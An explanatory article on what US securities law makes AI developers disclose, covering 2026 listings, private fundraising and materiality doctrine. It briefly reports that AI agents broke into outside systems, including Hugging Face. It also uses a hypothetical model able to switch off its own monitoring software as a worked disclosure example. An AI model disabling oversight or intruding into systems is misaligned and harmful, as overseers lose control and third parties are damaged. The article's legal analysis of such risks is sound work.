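# What securities law makes AI developers disclose, and whether it can influence them

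## Which AI developers are publicly traded, and what does that oblige them to do?

Securities law governs how companies raise money from investors and what they must tell those investors. In the United States, most of it comes from two statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new securities to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading in them. The 1934 act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that writes and enforces the disclosure rules.

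Both statutes apply to AI developers that raise money from the public, though Congress did not write either with AI in mind. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, spend enormous sums on computing, and in 2026 two of them sought money from the public: SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, in June, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has postponed its offering until 2027. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were publicly traded long before they built large language models.

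### Securities, registration and the prospectus

A security is a financial claim that people buy as an investment. The 1933 Act lists stocks, bonds, notes and other kinds, and adds a catch-all, the "investment contract". In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court defined this as an arrangement in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Anthropic's shares are ordinary stock, so they don't need this test, but the definition shows why Congress regulated securities. Buyers cannot inspect what they are buying first, and the people they give money to know far more about the business than they do.

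A company may not sell a security to the public until it has filed a registration statement with the SEC and that statement has taken effect. The main exemptions are for sales to institutions and wealthy individuals, and Anthropic and OpenAI both raised money that way for years. A US company usually registers its first public sale on Form S-1, which consists mainly of the prospectus that investors receive. The prospectus describes the business and who controls it, sets out the company's accounts, including annual accounts audited by an outside firm, gives management's explanation of the results, and lists the risk factors, which are things that could make the investment lose value.

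The company files a registration statement, the SEC's staff send comments, and the company amends the statement until the staff have no more comments. The company cannot sell the shares or accept offers to buy them until the statement takes effect, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*. By statute, a registration statement takes effect automatically twenty days after filing, which would often be before the staff had finished. Companies therefore include a standard paragraph that postpones the effective date until the SEC acts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has that paragraph on its opening pages.

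The staff check whether the prospectus is complete and clear, and leave buyers to decide whether the price is fair or the business sound. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries a notice that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares or ruled on the document's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

Several US states used to practise "merit review", which let officials block an offering they thought unfair or too risky. Massachusetts used it in 1980 to keep its residents out of Apple's first share sale. In 1996 Congress took this power away from the states for shares listed on national exchanges. So if a developer states in its prospectus that its product could contribute to a catastrophe, and the account is accurate and complete, the SEC has no power under these statutes to refuse the sale on the ground that the product is dangerous.

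### What a listed company files afterwards

A company that sells registered shares or lists them on an exchange becomes a reporting company and must keep filing disclosures for as long as it remains one. Most of what it discloses is in four documents.

- **The annual report (Form 10-K)** contains audited accounts, a description of the business, updated risk factors and management's discussion of the year.
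- **The interim report (Form 10-Q)** covers each of the first three quarters of the financial year. It is shorter, and its accounts are unaudited.
- **The current report (Form 8-K)** announces an event on a list that the SEC has drawn up, usually within four business days. The list includes the signing of a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, the departure of a chief executive, the dismissal of an auditor and a material cybersecurity incident. (A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably want it in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote.)
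- **The proxy statement** goes to shareholders before a meeting and tells them what they will vote on, who is standing for the board and how much the company pays its executives.

The chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify the annual and interim reports, which makes them personally answerable for what the company files.

The quarterly reporting requirement may change. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies replace the three 10-Qs with one half-yearly report, as Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026) describes. The quarterly requirement is still in force as of December 2026. In late November, A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) still listed the change as a proposal, with final rules expected in early 2027.

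A newly listed developer's reporting cycle starts slowly. Anthropic registered as a "non-accelerated filer", the usual class for a company with less than a year of public reporting. Companies in that class have 90 days after the end of the year to file a 10-K, while the largest established companies have 60. Anthropic's first annual report should therefore be due at the end of March 2027. Companies don't file a 10-Q for the fourth quarter, so Anthropic's first will cover January to March 2027 and be due in mid-May. Until the annual report arrives, shareholders have the prospectus, any 8-Ks and whatever else the company chooses to publish.

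### Who is listed

Disclosure duties apply to the company that issued the shares, so what an outsider can learn about an AI developer depends only partly on whether it is listed. If that company also sells advertising or launches satellites, its accounts cover those businesses too and may not report the AI work separately. The table is current as of December 2026. For the four large technology companies, it uses the business segments in their annual reports for fiscal 2025.

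| Developer | Status | Does the AI business report alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Gemini models) | Listed, Nasdaq | No. AI sold to cloud customers falls under Google Cloud; the cost of shared model development sits in a corporate line outside the segments |
| Microsoft | Listed, Nasdaq | No. Spread across its cloud, office-software and consumer segments |
| Meta (Muse models) | Listed, Nasdaq | No. Mostly inside the segment that holds Facebook and Instagram |
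| Amazon (Nova models) | Listed, Nasdaq | No. Mostly inside Amazon Web Services |
| xAI (Grok models) | Owned by SpaceX, which listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 | In part. It shares an AI segment with the social network X |
| Anthropic (Claude models) | Listed, Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI (GPT models) | Private; confidential draft S-1 submitted; listing planned for the first half of 2027 | Not yet; it would report alone |
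| Zhipu (GLM models) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Yes, under Hong Kong rules |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Yes, under Hong Kong rules |
| Mistral | Private at last report | No stock-market reports |
| DeepSeek | Private at last report | No stock-market reports |

Anthropic is thus the only company in the table that files with the SEC and does little besides develop and sell AI. SpaceX is an in-between case. Noqta (2026), a small news site, describes an AI segment made up of xAI, its Grok models and X, which was using up $2.5 billion a quarter. The site is a weak source for this figure, and SpaceX's own filings would be a better one. If SpaceX does define the segment this way, readers of its accounts can see roughly what the AI business costs, but not how that cost divides between training models and running a social network.

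### How SpaceX and Anthropic came to market

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed four months later, so xAI reached public investors as one division of a space company. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) reports that SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each on 11 June. This raised $75 billion, more than double the $29.4 billion from Saudi Aramco's 2019 listing. The shares closed their first day of trading at $160.95, up 19%, according to WAMC's *SpaceX stock skyrockets on high demand on first day of trading* (2026). The banks running the sale also bought extra shares at the offer price under an over-allotment option, which brought the total raised to $85.7 billion.

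Anthropic had begun the same process on 1 June, announcing in a short notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 and had not yet set the number of shares or the price (Anthropic 2026). The SEC allows confidential submission so that its staff can review a draft before competitors and the press see it. The company must then publish the registration statement at least fifteen days before it begins the roadshow, the round of presentations at which executives and bankers pitch the shares to large investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, nearly five months after the confidential draft.

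That first public version left blanks for the price and the number of shares. On 2 November Anthropic filed an amendment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. On 10 November, fifteen days after the public filing, Anthropic gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. It set the final price at $83 on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT on 19 November.

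The offering came to 980 million shares, up from a planned 825 million. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares, and existing holders, mainly the seven co-founders, sold the other 24 million or so. At $83 a share, the offering was worth $81.3 billion, of which nearly $2 billion went to those holders rather than to Anthropic. The company raised a further $26 billion in a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which The Tech Portal includes in its total of $107.3 billion. The day after trading began, EconoTimes reported that the banks had used their whole over-allotment option of 147 million shares, worth another $12.2 billion at the offer price.

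This was the largest initial public offering on record by money raised, but not by valuation. The Tech Portal values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all potential shares, compared with $1.77 trillion for SpaceX in June and the $2 trillion that people had discussed for Anthropic in early October. The shares fell below the listing price at one point in early trading, then recovered and were 45% above it in early December.

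The filing also disclosed figures that outsiders had previously pieced together from leaks. Revenue was $4.58 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Business Today reports a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026 and attributes it largely to the cost of computing in data centres. The Tech Portal attributes the losses mainly to a non-cash charge on the company's convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. Readers can check both explanations against the published accounts, and the second fits much better. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter after paying for its computing, which it could not have done if data-centre bills were driving a loss on this scale.

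### Why OpenAI has waited

On 8 June, a week after Anthropic's notice, OpenAI announced that it had also submitted a confidential S-1. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026), OpenAI left the timing open and mentioned "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company".

The first reported reasons for delaying OpenAI's IPO concerned price. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed reports that chief executive Sam Altman had turned down an earlier debut at a lower valuation and was holding out for $1 trillion. The New York Times reported that SpaceX's share price, which had jumped and then dropped soon after listing, strongly influenced OpenAI's thinking. In August, chief financial officer Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company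 in 2027, or possibly earlier if business went well.

In September, Sam Altman gave safety as a reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026. AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, including the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which he pointed to recent events in AI safety and called it "an ill-advised moment" for a listing. He added that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

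By 1 December OpenAI was planning to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). EconoTimes describes this as a delay from 2026, but Altman had already ruled out a 2026 listing in September, so the news was mainly the narrower date. There were also signs of financial strain. OpenAI had cut its latest private fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors wanted to buy less than it had hoped to sell. A few days later, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) put annualized revenue at the end of November at $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter.

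OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing before the July attack on Hugging Face and before Altman cited safety as a reason, which suggests that safety is not the whole explanation. Altman may still be sincere. A chief executive who expects to pause training runs might well prefer to do so without having to worry about a share price, and Altman was already discussing such pauses in September. Financial and safety motives could both explain the 2027 date, and because the draft S-1 is still confidential, outsiders have little beyond interviews and leaks to distinguish between them.

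## What can a developer keep to itself by staying private?

In March 2026 OpenAI announced $122 billion of private funding without publishing any accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, which gives its headline sums in Singapore dollars, reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Amazon made $35 billion of its share conditional. Even without that $35 billion, OpenAI raised roughly as much as SpaceX or Anthropic did by going public. A company takes on the duty to disclose when it sells securities to the public, lists them on an exchange or has a large number of shareholders of record, and it can raise almost any amount without doing any of these.

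### Private placements, bonds and employee share sales

The 1933 Act exempts sales that do not involve a public offering from registration. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers buyers who can "fend for themselves" because they have access to the information that a registration statement would contain. A sovereign wealth fund with billions to invest can demand to see a developer's accounts before buying, so the law leaves the fund to ask for them.

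Most companies use Regulation D, a set of SEC rules with a clearer test. Its Rule 506 allows a company to sell an unlimited amount of securities to accredited investors. These include most institutions with more than $5 million in assets, and individuals with a net worth above $1 million (not counting their home) or an income above $200,000 a year. A company that advertises the sale must verify that every buyer is accredited. One that doesn't advertise may also sell to as many as 35 non-accredited buyers who understand investments, but it must give them financial information.

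The company files a notice of a few pages, Form D, within fifteen days of the first sale. The company must name its directors and executives and state how much it is offering, how much it has sold and to how many investors. It need not provide accounts, risk factors, the share price or the investors' names, and it can decline to give even its approximate revenue. Some companies skip the form by relying directly on the 1933 Act's exemption.

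To borrow, a private company usually sells bonds under Rule 144A. It sells them to a bank, which immediately resells them to large institutions, generally those with at least $100 million invested in securities. The company must agree to give bondholders and prospective buyers a short description of its business and two years of financial statements if they ask. In practice, buyers usually get an offering memorandum that resembles a prospectus. The company doesn't file it with the SEC, and outsiders see it only if someone leaks it.

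Employee share sales bring the company no money, but they relieve one of the main pressures to go public. Staff who receive much of their pay in shares eventually want cash, so the company arranges for outside investors to buy from them. OpenAI did this in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*. If such a sale counts as a tender offer, SEC rules require it to stay open for at least twenty business days. When the company is private, the offer documents go to the employees but not to the SEC.

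### The 2,000-holder threshold

A company can become a reporting company without ever selling shares to the public. Section 12(g) of the 1934 Act requires registration once a company has more than $10 million in assets and enough holders of one class of its shares. The SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) puts the threshold at 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Under SEC rules, a company that exceeds the asset and holder thresholds on the last day of its financial year has 120 days to register. It then generally can't deregister until it has fewer than 300 holders, as Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers* explains.

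Until 2012, this threshold was 500 holders of any kind, including employees with shares. Google passed it in 2003 and filed for its IPO on the deadline the following April. In 2012 Congress raised the number and stopped counting employees, so a fast-growing company can now stay private for much longer.

The count also differs from the number of people who own a stake, because a holder of record is whoever appears on the company's list of shareholders. Under the rule in *Definition of securities “held of record”*, on the government's online copy of the regulations (eCFR), a corporation, partnership or other organisation counts as one holder however many people have money in it. The company may also leave out anyone who received their shares under an employee compensation plan. PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?* explains that when a bank only looks after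 shares for its clients, each client account counts separately. An investment vehicle counts as one holder only if it owns the shares itself and sells its clients stakes in the vehicle.

OpenAI has not published its number of holders, so this example uses an invented developer. Suppose it raises $3 billion from wealthy individuals through banks, about what OpenAI raised that way in March. If they invest an average of $250,000 each, there are 12,000 of them. The banks place them in eight investment vehicles of 1,500 clients each, because a vehicle with 2,000 holders might have to register too.

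| Who has a stake | People or institutions with money in it | Holders of record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies and institutions that bought directly | 150 | 150 |
| Backers of 40 venture capital funds | 3,000 | 40 |
| Bank clients in eight vehicles | 12,000 | 8 |
| Employees with shares from the company's plan | 5,000 | 0 |
| Individuals who bought shares from employees | 400 | 400 |
| **Total** | **20,550** | **598** |

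The company has more than 20,000 economic owners but is less than a third of the way to the threshold. If the 400 individual buyers are all accredited, it is even further from the limit of 500 non-accredited holders. Those buyers make up most of the count because the employee exclusion does not cover people who buy shares from employees. A private company therefore has good reason to restrict resales or steer them towards a few institutions.

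The bank vehicles are the part of this arrangement most open to challenge. If a company knows, or has reason to know, that people are using a form of holding "primarily to circumvent" the threshold, it must count the owners behind it. The invented company would then have 12,590 holders and would have to register. In 2011 Goldman Sachs planned to pool wealthy clients' money in a vehicle that would buy shares in Facebook, which was then close to the old limit of 500 holders. Goldman withdrew the offer from US clients because of the attention it drew, and SEC staff later cited the episode in a study of the evasion clause. But it is difficult to prove that a vehicle exists primarily to circumvent the threshold, because a bank can say, often truthfully, that it pools clients to simplify administration and collect its fees. The threshold is therefore unlikely to force a well-advised AI developer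 to register, which is one reason for proposals to base the duty on a company's size instead.

### What employees and large investors learn

Employees of a private company can learn more about its finances than the public can. Rule 701 exempts from registration the shares and options that a private company gives its staff as pay. If these exceed $10 million in a year, as they easily will at a company worth a trillion dollars, the company must give the recipients financial statements no more than 180 days old and a description of the risks. Employees with options must receive this information before they exercise them.

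Options also have their own exemption from the holder threshold. A rule the SEC (2007) adopted lets a private company with many option holders leave the options unregistered if it meets certain conditions, including that it keeps giving the holders information about its risks and finances.

The company can make confidentiality a condition of access and show the documents only on a secure website. Even so, Google avoided this kind of disclosure before its IPO. In a 2005 settlement, the SEC found that Google had granted more than $80 million of options without registering them or giving employees the required financial information, which Google had worried would reach competitors.

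Large investors can negotiate for information from a private developer. Their investment agreements typically entitle them to quarterly and annual accounts and a budget, and the largest may get a board seat or the right to send an observer. In return, they agree to keep the information confidential. Small investors have less bargaining power, and someone who invests through a bank's investment vehicle may learn little beyond what the bank passes on.

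The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers private sales as well as public ones. A developer that shows false revenue figures to a venture fund, or tells it a half-truth, can face the same kind of fraud claim as a listed company. In 2018 the SEC sued the blood-testing company Theranos for fraud over more than $700 million it had raised privately. But the rule mostly governs what a company chooses to say. It doesn't require a private developer to publish anything, and the public can't check statements made in a confidential data room.

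### What comes out through listed partners

Much of the reliable financial information about OpenAI comes from Microsoft. Microsoft owned about 24% of OpenAI in September 2026 and uses the equity method, the usual treatment for a stake large enough to give influence without control. Each quarter it adds its share of OpenAI's profit or loss to its own results. For the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft reported that OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* relayed an estimate of OpenAI's total loss based on this figure.

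If $3.1 billion is 27% of the loss, the whole loss is about $11.5 billion, which matches that estimate. The calculation is rough, because $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure and Microsoft's stake became 27% in a restructuring the following month. Still, it let outsiders estimate a loss that OpenAI itself had no duty to reveal.

The method stopped working in the next quarter, when Microsoft recorded a $7.6 billion gain from OpenAI. A post on Bubbles about a later Microsoft filing attributes most of the gains over that financial year to dilution. When OpenAI issues new shares at a high price, Microsoft owns a smaller percentage of a company with much more money, and accounting rules can treat any resulting increase in the value of its share as a gain. For the March 2026 quarter, Microsoft (2026) reported a loss of only $14 million from OpenAI. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release then reported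 a gain of $207 million for the September quarter. Microsoft's stake had slipped from 25% to 24% over those three months, so a dilution gain may have covered its share of a loss. The net figure doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had become profitable.

Microsoft also discloses what it earns from OpenAI as a customer and partner, which was $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reading of the filing, adds that OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June.

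Microsoft did not say how much of the $10 billion came from cloud services and how much from its share of OpenAI's revenue. TechCrunch puts that share at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. If OpenAI's revenue was running at no more than the $50 billion a year reported for November, Microsoft's share would be at most $2.5 billion a quarter, leaving at least $7.5 billion for cloud services. The 20% and $50 billion figures both come from unconfirmed press reports, which outsiders typically have to rely on when estimating a private company's finances.

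Before Anthropic listed, Amazon and Alphabet disclosed less about how it was doing. They carried their stakes at values that rose when Anthropic sold shares at a higher price, so readers of their accounts could learn something about its valuation but almost nothing about its losses. For the third quarter of 2025, Amazon reported $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains from its Anthropic investments. Alphabet reported an $8 billion gain on an unnamed private company early that year, and the press identified the company as Anthropic.

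SoftBank, which is listed in Tokyo, treats its OpenAI stake similarly, and gains on OpenAI made up much of its profit in the second half of 2025. Its share price also reflects news about OpenAI. Dina reports that SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October 2026, and that its shares fell as much as 13% in June when OpenAI's listing looked likely to be delayed.

A private developer's suppliers also disclose some information about it. UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded* reports that Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, said it had secured the financing for its part of the work. That was useful to Oracle's shareholders, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI can pay the bills. A partner's disclosure duties depend on what matters to its own investors. Less would become public if OpenAI bought more of its computing from private suppliers.

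### OpenAI's current round, private and registered

OpenAI's latest fundraising shows how little a private company has to confirm. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* says that early in the round, Bloomberg and CNBC reported target valuations that differed by $150 billion, and OpenAI declined to comment. CNBC also reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates might combine their investment with a deal to supply OpenAI with computing capacity.

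By 6 November, OpenAI had raised about $11 billion in this funding round from investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg's unnamed sources and adds that OpenAI was working with banks to reach wealthy individuals and retail investors. If OpenAI is relying on Regulation D, few if any ordinary savers can buy directly, so "retail" probably means accredited individuals, or people who own funds that hold OpenAI shares. EconoTimes reported that the round was still open on 1 December.

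The table lists what OpenAI avoids publishing by staying private. It would have to disclose much the same information whether it registered for an IPO or because it had crossed the holder threshold. Either way, it would also be subject to the rules on shareholder votes, trading by insiders and reports by holders of more than 5%, which LawCast's *Section 12(g) Registration* (2021) sets out.

| Subject | What outsiders have now | What OpenAI would have to publish |
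| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, costs and losses | Leaks, executives' remarks, Microsoft's filings | Audited accounts, normally for three years, with management's explanation; then regular updates |
| Share sales | Press reports that may conflict; a Form D if OpenAI files one | Date, amount and price of private sales over the past three years; prompt notice of later sales of 1% or more of a class of shares |
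| Owners | Names that investors or the press release | Each holder of more than 5%, and the stakes of directors and senior executives |
| Major contracts | Announcements by the parties | The most important contracts themselves, with some terms blacked out |
| Executive pay | Scattered reports | Pay of the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executives |
| Dealings with insiders | Press investigations | Transactions above $120,000 in which a director, senior executive or large holder has a material interest |
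| Lawsuits | Court records | A description of material cases |
| Risks | Blog posts and safety reports, in OpenAI's own format | Risk factors, with updates |
| Sudden events | What OpenAI announces | A current report for each event on the SEC's list |
| AI safety incidents | Voluntary posts, and whatever AI-specific reporting laws make public | Those that securities rules make reportable |

Amazon's conditional $35 billion for OpenAI shows why the contracts matter. In February, Tom's Hardware could report only that the money depended on unnamed conditions. A month later, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times said that OpenAI had to either go public or reach artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If OpenAI had been registered with the SEC, it would probably have had to file the agreement, and readers could have looked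 for how the parties define artificial general intelligence and who decides whether OpenAI has reached it.

OpenAI has presumably already written up most of the right-hand column in its confidential draft S-1. If it abandons the offering before filing publicly, it does not have to publish the draft.

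## When does a fact about an AI system have to be told to investors?

Suppose a developer's engineers find that its newest model can switch off the software that monitors it. The company has to tell investors only if some rule requires it to disclose the fact, and most disclosure rules let companies leave out facts that are not material. If no rule requires disclosure, the company may lawfully keep quiet even about a material fact.

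### What makes a fact material

The definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five of its people on TSC's board before the two companies asked shareholders to approve National's takeover of the rest. A shareholder sued because the proxy statement left out facts about how much control National already had and whether the terms were good.

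The appeals court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too low and changed "might" to "would". Under its test, a missing fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when deciding how to vote. The shareholder who sues does not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. In a version of the test that later cases often quote, the Court said the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

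Justice Thurgood Marshall explained that under a lower standard, managers afraid of being sued might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". An AI developer could do this easily, since it may run thousands of tests on a single model. The Court also held that a judge should decide materiality without a trial only when reasonable minds could not differ. Companies therefore often have to decide what to disclose without knowing whether a court would agree.

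Many facts about AI systems concern events that may never happen. The Supreme Court dealt with such events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then accepted an offer from the company it had been talking to. Shareholders who had sold their shares in the meantime sued.

Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree in principle on price and structure. The Court rejected this cut-off and adopted a test from an earlier case, under which a court weighs how likely an event is and how much it would matter to the company. Board resolutions, instructions to bankers and negotiations between the principals are evidence of how likely a merger is. For an AI risk, a court might look for similar signs that management took it seriously, such as a decision to halt a training run.

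The Court quoted an appeals judge who reasoned that takeover talks can be material even when they will probably fail, because a takeover is the death of a small company. By the same reasoning, a small chance of an incident that would ruin a developer could be material. But the Court expressly limited its ruling to mergers and did not address other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts. Lower courts have since applied the test beyond mergers.

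A company also cannot dismiss a danger simply because it has few recorded cases. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug maker had received reports that users of its cold remedy lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports could not be material without a statistically significant increase in risk. The Court refused to require statistical significance, according to the law firm Proskauer. But it added that the mere existence of such reports does not by itself make them material, so one strange episode in an AI test would not automatically be material either.

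### Why a percentage does not settle it

Accountants have often treated an error of less than 5% in a company's accounts as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), known as SAB 99, allows this rule of thumb as a first step but warns against relying on it alone. A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, conceals an unlawful transaction or affects a part of the business that management has called important to its future.

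SAB 99 is the view of the SEC's staff, not a rule of the Commission. It covers only errors in financial statements, and in a footnote the staff decline to address whether events can matter to investors for non-financial reasons. Its approach has lasted, however. Thomson Reuters (2024) reported that experts at a meeting of the SEC's investor advisory committee saw no need to change the guidance on materiality.

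An example shows what happens when someone tries to put numbers into the *Basic* test. Take a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly the value that WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives for Anthropic at its offering. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a safety incident that would destroy a third of that value:

- loss if the incident happens: $1.5 trillion × 1/3 = $500 billion
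- expected yearly loss: 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion
- expected loss as a share of the company's value: $5 billion ÷ $1.5 trillion = 0.33%

The $5 billion is more than Anthropic's entire revenue in 2025, which suggests that the risk is material. But 0.33% is tiny compared with the ordinary movement of the share price. WGCU reports that Anthropic's shares fell 13% on their first day, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close. The *Basic* test doesn't specify which comparison to make or how large the result must be. An average also hides the small chance of losing $500 billion at once, which many investors would worry about most.

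The result is also very sensitive to the probability.

| Yearly chance of the incident | Expected yearly loss | Share of company's value | Chance of at least one incident in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | 0.033% | 1% |
| 1% | $5 billion | 0.33% | 10% |
| 10% | $50 billion | 3.3% | 65% |

A company would struggle to defend not telling investors about a 10% yearly chance of losing a third of its value. If the chance were 0.1%, it could reasonably argue that the risk was too remote to require disclosure. But nobody has a long record of such incidents to calculate how often they happen, and two competent engineers could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

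Whether a fact changes the "total mix" of information also depends on what investors already believe. If they assume a 1% risk and the developer's tests raise its estimate to 10%, learning this would increase the yearly loss they expect by $45 billion, or 3% of the company's value. If they had assumed 10% all along, they would learn little from the same result.

Whether an incident is material also depends on the size of the company. An incident that costs $50 billion equals 3.3% of the value of a $1.5 trillion developer, but only 1.25% of the value of a $4 trillion technology group with many other businesses. The same kind of model failure could therefore be material for Anthropic but not for a much larger company.

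### When a company has a duty to speak

US securities law does not generally require companies to disclose every material fact. In a footnote to *Basic*, the Court wrote that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless the company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. Basic's mistake was to deny that it was in merger talks. The SEC's solicitor, Paul Gonson, told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that the footnote might matter more than everything the opinion said about full disclosure.

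A duty to disclose most often comes from an SEC form. If a specific requirement in the form for a registration statement or periodic report covers the fact, the company must include it. For example, Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires management to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income.

Trading can also create a duty to disclose. Executives who know a material secret must disclose it or refrain from trading in the company's shares, and courts generally apply the same rule to a company that buys back its own shares. The limits of this duty have long been unclear. Langevoort, a securities-law scholar, co-wrote a 2004 article on the confusion in the insider-trading cases, "The Muddled Duty to Disclose" (cited in Langevoort 2025).

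Finally, a company that chooses to speak must not tell half the truth. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to apply from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

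Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the threat and that the omission was therefore fraud. The Court unanimously disagreed. Part (b) of Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements and omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so a court must first find a statement that the missing fact would correct. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quotes the opinion's definition of a pure omission, which occurs when a speaker "says nothing" in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

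The ruling limits what investors can sue for under one part of one rule. The SEC can still enforce Item 303. Section 11 of the 1933 Act also expressly covers a registration statement that omits a required fact, so the statement a company files to go public must meet a stricter standard than its later reports.

The table applies these rules to the model that can switch off its monitoring, assuming that the finding is material and not yet public.

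| What the developer does | Position under US rules |
| --- | --- |
| Says nothing, with no report due | No general duty under the federal statutes. Nasdaq's listing rules call for prompt disclosure of material news, with exceptions |
| Answers questions with "no comment" | Generally the same as saying nothing |
| Omits the finding from an annual report that should have included it | The SEC can act. Investors can use Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission makes a statement misleading |
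| Tells investors that the model's monitoring is reliable | False or misleading |
| Omits the finding from a registration statement that should have included it | Section 11 also applies |
| Buys back its own shares | It must generally disclose the finding first or not trade |

AI developers publish test results and safety policies, and give interviews about the dangers of their products. Withholding a fact could make any specific statement in these misleading, so a developer that talks a lot about safety is more exposed to legal claims over half-truths than a competitor that says less. A company can also mislead by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred.

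### Harm to people who own no shares

Courts generally assume that a reasonable investor cares about financial returns. If an AI system injures people who own none of the company's shares, the injury matters to that investor only to the extent that it affects the company's cash flow, for example through damages, fines, lost customers or new regulation. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to make companies report comprehensively on their environmental effects.

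Anthropic described many of its risks as risks to its business. It warned that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The State of AI, a newsletter, had predicted that developers would describe catastrophe as a business risk. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". So a company can mention harm to the public, but the materiality test doesn't give that harm any weight of its own.

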